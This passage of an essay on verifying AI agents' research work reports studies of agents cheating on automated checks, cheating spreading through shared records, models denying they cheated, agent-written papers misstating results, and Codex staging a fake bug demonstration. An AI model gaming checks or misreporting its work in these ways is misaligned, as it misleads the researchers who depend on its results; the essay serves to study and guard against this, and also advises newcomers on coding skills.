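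Agents that share records can also learn bad methods from one another. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents that could see their teammates' submissions. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94% cheated. When an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% of agents still cheated. Some agents then moved to a new problem with an empty record. Of those that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had seen only an empty record.

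Vaid's study covered cheating to pass an automated check, and honest mistakes may spread differently. Still, a team that finds a bad result should probably remove it from both its slides and the logs its next agents will read. Goodfire's claim holds for side experiments, but in a chain of experiments, the first result needs checking before the second experiment starts.

### Less cheating, but still the wrong numbers

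Goodfire expected many of these faults to disappear as models improved, and outright cheating does seem to have become rare in the best ones. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports 4.1% for both Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, 14.1% for the older Claude Opus 5, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. These figures are rough because each model ran each variant only five times. The interval for Opus 5.5, for example, is 1.2% to 7.8%.

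These rates may not carry over to research, because the tasks were not research experiments. If they did, a team running 40 experiments could expect cheating in about 0.3 of them with GPT-6.2 Astra, 1.6 with Fable 5.2 and 25 with Gemini 3.8 Flash. Asking the agent whether it cheated is also a poor check. Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that all five leading models the UK AI Security Institute tested on cybersecurity tasks cheated, and that most would not admit it.

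Audits of agent-written papers suggest that cheating is the smaller part of the problem. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared 117 papers by three agents with the code and logs behind them. The papers covered 13 computer science topics, including interpretability. Mismatches appeared in 5% of the papers by Codex, 31% of those by Claude Code and 77% of those by Kimi Code. Some papers reported results that differed from the output files, and others described components that the code didn't contain. Codex had the fewest mismatches partly because it attempted less, and 41% of its papers were based on too few experiments.

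An AI reviewer that saw only the manuscripts gave Claude Code's papers an average of 5.45 out of 10, slightly above the 5.42 it gave to human submissions to a leading conference. Different AI reviewers that could also inspect the code and logs scored Claude Code's papers 0.85 points lower. Because the reviewers differed, the extra evidence may not explain the whole drop, but Zhang and colleagues also inspected the papers themselves and found problems that the text alone did not reveal.

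The agents in that study used models from early 2026. Alfaqeeh and colleagues analysed a later benchmark, in which nine agents each wrote 15 papers, mostly in the physical and computational sciences. Only 21 of the 135 submissions passed an AI judge's integrity check, 11 of them by GPT-6 Astra. Claude Opus 5.5, which rarely cheats in Gray Swan's tests, passed on 4 of its 15. The judge failed any paper that missed a single criterion, so Opus 5.5 passed on few papers despite meeting about 90% of the criteria. A second judge, using a different model, regraded 30 of the submissions and passed twice as many of them as the first judge had.

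The criteria for overt cheating almost never applied. Most failures were mismatches between the paper and the work behind it. When annotators checked a sample of 256 numerical claims, about four in five of the unsupported numbers were in the agent's files but came from the wrong run, metric or experiment. Checking only that a number appears somewhere in the files misses 87–95% of these errors. A researcher reading an agent's report therefore needs to identify the run that produced each important number and open its output.

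### Four checks, from cheapest to most expensive

A researcher can check raw outputs in minutes by opening the files that the run itself wrote and reading a random sample of prompts, replies and grades. Replies that run on can reveal a missing end-of-sequence token, and the sample often reveals a wrong chat template or invented data. She shouldn't rely on evidence that the agent has prepared. In *Agentic test processes, LLM benchmarks, and other notes on agentic coding*, Luu describes asking Codex in 2025 to show which change had introduced a bug. Codex produced a convincing video of the feature working before the change and failing after it. Luu tried to reproduce the bug by hand and found that Codex had staged the failure in an artificial browser environment.

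The errors she finds also depend on what the code saves. In the grader example, suppose a quarter of the 60 ungraded transcripts are deceptive. Then only 15 of the 200 rows have a visibly wrong label, and a sample of ten rows will miss all of them about 45% of the time. If the code also saves the grader's reply, all 60 failures are visible, and a sample of ten will miss them all less than 3% of the time. Reading outputs doesn't catch an unshuffled evaluation set, because each row looks fine by itself. It is also a poor way to catch a bad learning rate, since the replies may look just like those from a method that doesn't work.

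Testing the code on a case with a known answer might take an hour or two. The researcher can run the grader on ten plainly deceptive transcripts and ten honest ones. She can also run the model on a standard benchmark and compare its score with the published one, which should expose a wrong chat template. To check her fine-tuning code, she can train the model to do something easy, such as answer in French. If that fails, a null result on the real question means little. These tests can still miss problems that occur only in the real data. For example, a grader may label all twenty test transcripts correctly because they are short, but fail on long ones.

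A researcher should choose the test cases herself. Salesforce's *VIBEPASS* asked 12 models to write tests that would expose a known bug in almost correct solutions to programming puzzles. On average, 86% of their test inputs were valid, but only 61% triggered the bug.

A review by a different model is cheap to run, but the researcher has to spend time on its false alarms. Such a review can catch mistakes visible in the code, such as an error handler that returns "not deceptive", but *VIBEPASS* found that models misjudged whether code was faulty almost 30% of the time. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) gave ten newer models pairs of implementations of the same request, one right and one wrong. Lenient reviewers, including all four Claude models, accepted 77–95% of the wrong ones. The strict reviewers, all from OpenAI, rejected 41–58% of the correct ones. The models told right from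 wrong in only 4–19% of pairs.

These results are a good reason to treat the review as a list of things to check, never as approval. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) found that a review by a strong different model did best among single reviews, though the advantage could be due to chance. Reviews by weaker models were no better than a second look by the original model. Asking for a list of faults is also safer than asking for a corrected version. *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (2026) describes a reviewer that replaced correct code with code that failed hidden tests. A reviewer that sees only the code will also miss problems in the data, and it can't detect that the experiment tests a different question from the one the researcher intended.

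Re-implementing the key result takes the longest, which is why Nanda reserves it for the few experiments a paper depends on. Someone writes the experiment again from a description, without looking at the original code, and runs it on new data. If this version also detects 80% of true effects and passes 5% of false ones, the 3.2 true and 5.4 false findings from the buggy team shrink to about 2.6 and 0.3. About 90% of the surviving results are then true, up from 37%, but the check also discards a fifth of the true findings. A mismatch doesn't show which version is wrong. *Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference* (2026) reports that AI-assisted audits have led researchers to correct their papers, but warns that an auditor's own mistakes can make sound results look false.

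The 90% figure holds only if the two versions are independent. If both use the same flawed definition of deception, or call the grader through the same function with the faulty error handler, they will produce the same wrong answer. Re-implementing an experiment on top of shared code such as Hughes and Perez's safety-tooling therefore won't reveal bugs in that code.

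## What newcomers gain and lose by not writing the code

Anyone who checks an agent's experiment has to recognise a wrong line of code or an odd result. People have usually learned to do that by writing code and fixing their own mistakes, which newcomers can now skip. BlueDot Impact, which runs free courses for people entering AI safety, tells them to skip it, at least in a short project.

### The argument for vibe coding a sprint

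Sam Dower made the case on 13 March 2026, in BlueDot Impact's *Why you should vibe-code your AI safety research sprint project*. The sprint is a 30-hour project, meant mainly for graduates of BlueDot's technical course, and Dower thinks participants should leave all the coding to language models or agents. The argument has five premises:

- The hours are fixed.
- The skill to build in them is research taste.
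- Taste develops only through many iterations.
- An agent writes in minutes what would take a newcomer hours.
- She can check that the code does what she intended by questioning the model that wrote it.

Participants have a fixed number of working hours but can spread them over several weeks. In the January 2026 round they had five weeks, which came to about six hours a week. An overnight run therefore takes up almost none of their working time, while an evening spent on a broken import uses a large part of the week's hours.

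By research taste, Dower means choosing which experiments to run, forming hypotheses worth testing, and adjusting one's intuitions when a result is surprising. The post links to an essay by Nanda on the subject, but Nanda would have newcomers learn things in a different order. He sorts research skills by how quickly a person finds out whether she did well:

- Minutes to hours: writing experiment code, running and debugging it, and interpreting a single result.
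- Days: understanding the field's concepts, exploring without getting stuck, and writing up.
- Weeks: choosing the next experiment, knowing when to drop a direction, and recognising a bad idea without spending a project on it.
- Months: having good research ideas, which he considers the core of taste.

Nanda advises people to start with the fast skills and mostly ignore taste at first, relying on a mentor's taste or extending a published paper. Under Dower's advice, people leave one of the fastest skills to an agent and practise the slow ones. In a thirty-hour sprint, a newcomer can choose the next experiment several times but can usually find out only once whether a project was a good idea. So the sprint can teach part of what Dower calls taste, but rather little of what Nanda means by it.

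Invented numbers make the claim about iterations easier to test. Suppose each experiment takes an hour and a half to design and interpret, plus three and a half hours to code by hand. The newcomer finishes six in a sprint. If an agent cuts the coding to half an hour, she finishes fifteen, or ten if she also spends an hour checking each one. Now suppose a quarter of the unchecked results are wrong, but only a twentieth of the checked ones are. She then gets about eleven correct results and four wrong ones without checking, compared with nine or ten correct and perhaps one wrong with checking. On these numbers Dower is right to recommend the agent, but most of the additional results the newcomer gets by not checking are wrong.

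Newcomers can also train their judgement without running experiments or writing code. Nanda suggests reading a paper's introduction, stopping to predict the methods and results, and then checking those predictions against the paper. Someone with a mentor can write down what she expects the mentor to say before each meeting.

It is hard to dispute in late 2026 that an agent can write a standard experiment in minutes. Dower's argument is weakest on how long it takes to find out whether the code is right.

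### Asking the model whether its code is right

Dower tells participants to get a summary of the code from the same model and "keep asking it questions until you are confident it is doing it right". But if the model misread the request when it wrote the code, its explanation may well repeat the mistake. For example, if asked to summarize the faulty script that labels every failed grading "not deceptive", the model might answer that the script handles grading failures without interrupting the run, which is true and sounds like good engineering. The newcomer would have to ask which label a failed transcript receives, and somebody who knows to ask that is already close to finding the bug. Each fluent answer also makes the newcomer more confident, whether or not the code is right.

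In an interview with Robert Wiblin recorded in July 2025, Nanda said people were too passive when they asked a model to summarize a paper, because it is hard to tell from a summary whether one has understood anything. He preferred to explain the paper to the model in his own words and ask what he had missed. The same approach should work for code. The newcomer writes down what she thinks each step does and asks a different model to find where her account differs from the code. Models tend to flatter, so Nanda recommends presenting the text as somebody else's.

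Some of the most useful checking takes no engineering skill. BlueDot Impact published Alexis Wang's sprint project on a benchmark for sycophancy, the tendency of models to side with the user. The benchmark gives a model a moral dispute from Reddit, then the same dispute rewritten from the other person's side. A sycophantic model agrees with the narrator both times. Wang found that automated rewriting had lost important details in 52% of the posts. Using only the faithful versions lowered the measured sycophancy rate by 13 percentage points. Questioning a model about the code would probably not have revealed the lost details, because the fault was in the data.

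### Learning a library with an assistant

A randomised experiment supports the worry that people who delegate code understand it less. Shen and Tamkin (2026) ran it through Anthropic's fellowship for safety researchers and describe it in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*. They gave 52 programmers two small tasks in Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. None of the programmers had used Trio before. Half could use a chat assistant based on GPT-4o, which had access to their code and could produce a full solution on request. The other half had only the instructions and web search. Everyone had 35 minutes and was told to work fast. All the participants then took a quiz, without AI, on debugging, reading code and the library's concepts.

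The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.39), but scored lower on the quiz. Anthropic reports average scores of 50% with AI and 67% without, while the paper reports a gap of 4.15 points out of 27, or 15 percentage points. The gap is about three-quarters of a standard deviation, is unlikely to be chance (p = 0.01), and was widest on the debugging questions. More than half of the participants had been coding for seven years or more, although Anthropic describes them as mostly junior. The AI users scored lower at every level of experience.

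Shen and Tamkin think errors explain much of the gap in quiz scores. The median participant without AI hit three errors, compared with one in the AI group. Many of these errors came from misusing the library in ways the quiz covered, so participants who had to work out the cause were in effect studying for the quiz.

Shen and Tamkin also watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users by how they had worked:

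| Way of using the assistant | People | Average minutes | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Began with questions, then delegated everything | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Had it fix and verify the code repeatedly | 4 | 31 | 24% |
| Asked only conceptual questions | 7 | 22 | 65% |
| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 24 | 68% |
| Had it write the code, then asked about it | 2 | 24 | 86% |

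The twelve people in the top three rows averaged about 33%, and the twelve in the bottom three averaged about 69%, as much as the group without AI. This doesn't prove that asking questions preserves learning, because people chose their own way of working, and those who asked about concepts might have learned more anyway. The groups are also tiny, and the 86% comes from only two people.

Still, the bottom row most closely matches what Dower recommends and is the best evidence for that advice. Questioning a model about its code may well teach a person how the code works. But the assistant in this experiment could solve both tasks correctly, so the participants were mostly asking about working code. The result gives no reason to think their questions would have exposed a bug.

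Participants who retyped the assistant's code scored about the same as those who pasted it, but took longer. The benefit of writing code oneself seems to come from deciding what to write and finding out why it fails.

The experiment lasted about an hour and the quiz followed immediately, so the results can't show what participants remembered a month later. The experiment also used a chat assistant that was already old in January 2026. Shen and Tamkin did not test agents, but they expect agents to reduce learning further because they require even less effort from the user.

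### What students learn over a whole course

*A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (Maier, Gunzenhäuser and colleagues, 2026) gives a milder picture. It combined 23 studies of programming published up to December 2025, too early to include Shen and Tamkin's. Effects are in standard deviations, so 0.5 means that the average person with AI did half a standard deviation better than the average person without it.

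The pooled effect on productivity was 0.33 (interval 0.09 to 0.58). It was 0.73 in laboratory experiments and close to zero in open-source projects, which is more consistent with METR's trials than with most users' enthusiasm. Ten studies with 1,069 students gave an effect on learning of 0.14 (interval −0.18 to 0.47), so the true effect could be zero.

The learning figure combines exams that allowed AI with exams that didn't. When AI was allowed, students who had learned with it did much better than those who had not (an effect of 0.76). In exams without AI, the effect was −0.06, with an interval from −0.36 to 0.24. Only three studies allowed AI in the exam, but the difference makes sense because scores in those exams partly reflect the AI's abilities.

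So students don't usually show the large loss that Shen and Tamkin found. Most of these students had weeks of teaching around their use of AI, whereas the programmers learning Trio had half an hour and were told to hurry. A sprint participant working alone with an agent and a deadline is probably more like the programmers.

### From programming skill to research skill

No participant in these studies chose a research question or had to decide whether a surprising result was real. The exams measured some of the skills Nanda classes as fast, and perhaps the start of a slower one, spotting subtle bugs. They provide no evidence for or against Dower's claim that vibe coding builds taste, an effect nobody seems to have measured.

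How much a lost programming skill matters also depends on the work the newcomer does next. A newcomer who sends prompts to a model over the internet and counts the refusals may never need to know how her script handles simultaneous requests. One who plans to spend a year in interpretability will use the same few libraries every day, and gaps in her understanding will keep slowing her down. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) treats learning as specific to a person and a subject, so an expert programmer counts as a learner when she picks up an unfamiliar library, as a senior engineer does in her first week of interpretability.

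The most worrying loss for safety researchers is in debugging, which is close to the skill they need for checking agents. In *Verification-Conditioned Use*, Bastos and Ribeiro (2026) interviewed 13 interns and junior developers in Brazil and found that they decided whether to use AI mainly based on whether they could check the result. One used it only for things she already knew how to do. Bastos and Ribeiro warn that shallow learning with AI makes it harder to build the judgement needed to check AI. Their evidence is self-reports from a small group, but Shen and Tamkin's debugging scores suggest the same problem.

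### Engineers without taste, and the reverse

Two kinds of newcomer stand to gain from coding agents, and Dower's advice suits them very differently.

A software engineer moving into safety can read the agent's code, and she has years of practice at distrusting code that runs the first time. She still has to learn the mistakes specific to machine learning, such as a badly chosen learning rate. She mostly lacks a sense of which questions are worth asking. Spending thirty hours writing code by hand would exercise a skill she already has, so she loses little by delegating the coding.

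Newcomers from philosophy or psychology may have good questions but very little engineering skill, and without an agent they might not be able to run the experiment. *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before* (Choudhuri, 2026) reports that 36.9% of 331 Microsoft developers described using AI for work they previously couldn't do. These were professional programmers, and the gain may be greater for people who can barely program. But they are also the least able to tell when the agent has gone wrong. BlueDot Impact suggests that sprint participants who aren't comfortable coding do a written project instead, which is in tension with the idea that an agent can do all the coding.

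Employers still seem to want engineering skill. MATS Research interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in the last quarter of 2025, and heard that senior engineers get far more out of AI tools than junior ones. The seniors notice badly designed code and correct it, while the juniors often accept it and build something that others have to rewrite. Dower argues that coding with AI is a skill worth practising in itself, but on this evidence a good part of that skill is knowing how to code. Nanda wrote in 2025 that weak engineering was among the most common reasons his team turned down otherwise promising researchers. For BlueDot Impact's *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs*, managers described engineers who could make sound decisions about complex systems and start work with little supervision. BlueDot even tells people with strong technical skills to apply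 for jobs first and do a project later, in *Should you do an AI safety research / engineering project?*

In interviews with MATS Research, technical organisations mostly wanted people who can quickly run experiments on an existing agenda, and named research taste as perhaps the hardest skill to find. They expect to need fewer juniors to run such experiments within two to five years, but this is a forecast, and MATS had not formally checked how accurate its similar 2024 report was.

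Dower also says that people get their next opportunity by sharing a project. *What 38 AI Safety Hiring Managers Told Us They're Looking For* (Barnes, 2025) gives this some support. The leaders Barnes surveyed for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours urged applicants to publish their work, including things they had built with AI. Several thought a BlueDot course or a fellowship could be enough background for a talented person, except for technical research jobs. MATS Research's interviewees trusted direct experience of working with someone, or a colleague's recommendation, more than publications. This preference may grow stronger as agents make presentable projects easier to produce.

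None of these surveys compares how many people moved into safety research before and after coding agents arrived, or how well they did. The tools have clearly made it easier to attempt a project, but there is no good evidence yet that they have made it easier to get a research job.

### The same sprint for three purposes

How much code a newcomer should write depends on what she wants from the 30 hours. In one sprint project, for example, Ivan Wiryadi took probes that other researchers had trained to recognise high-stakes conversations and tested whether they still worked when the conversations were translated into Indonesian. Probes are simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations. BlueDot Impact reports that the average score on one Llama model fell only from 0.905 to 0.896. The score is the chance that a probe ranks a random high-stakes conversation above a random ordinary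 one.

A newcomer could spend a sprint on the same question in three ways. The hours below are only a suggestion.

| Hours spent on | To learn a library | To test an idea | To publish a result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code by hand | 18 | 0 | 7 |
| Briefing agents | 1 | 5 | 4 |
| Reading code | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| Reading outputs and choosing next steps | 5 | 17 | 5 |
| Writing up | 2 | 4 | 8 |

A newcomer who wants to learn a library for working with model internals should write the central part of the code herself: loading the model, extracting the activations, training a probe and computing its score. This might take 150 lines. She can ask an assistant about concepts but should try to fix her own errors first, since she will probably learn the most from them. An agent can draw the charts. She may end a research sprint with one clumsy experiment and no finding, which would be fine.

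If she wants to know whether the idea is any good, she can follow Dower and write none of the code. She should still read the 50 or so lines that determine the result, including where the labels come from, which activations the probe sees and how the code handles failures. Before looking at Indonesian, she has the agent reproduce the published English score, because if the pipeline gets English wrong, she can't learn anything from its results in another language. She spends most of her time reading translated conversations next to the probe's scores and deciding what to try next. This approach gives her the most practice at choosing experiments.

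A newcomer who wants to publish should run fewer experiments and read much more, including every line of code behind any number she reports. She should then re-implement the main comparison by hand. A result as small as Wiryadi's needs particular care. A bug that randomly flipped the labels of about 1% of the Indonesian conversations, in a set with equal numbers of both kinds, would lower the score by roughly the same 0.009. If she can't yet write the main comparison herself, she should find a collaborator who can, or publish the work as a preliminary result and release the code.
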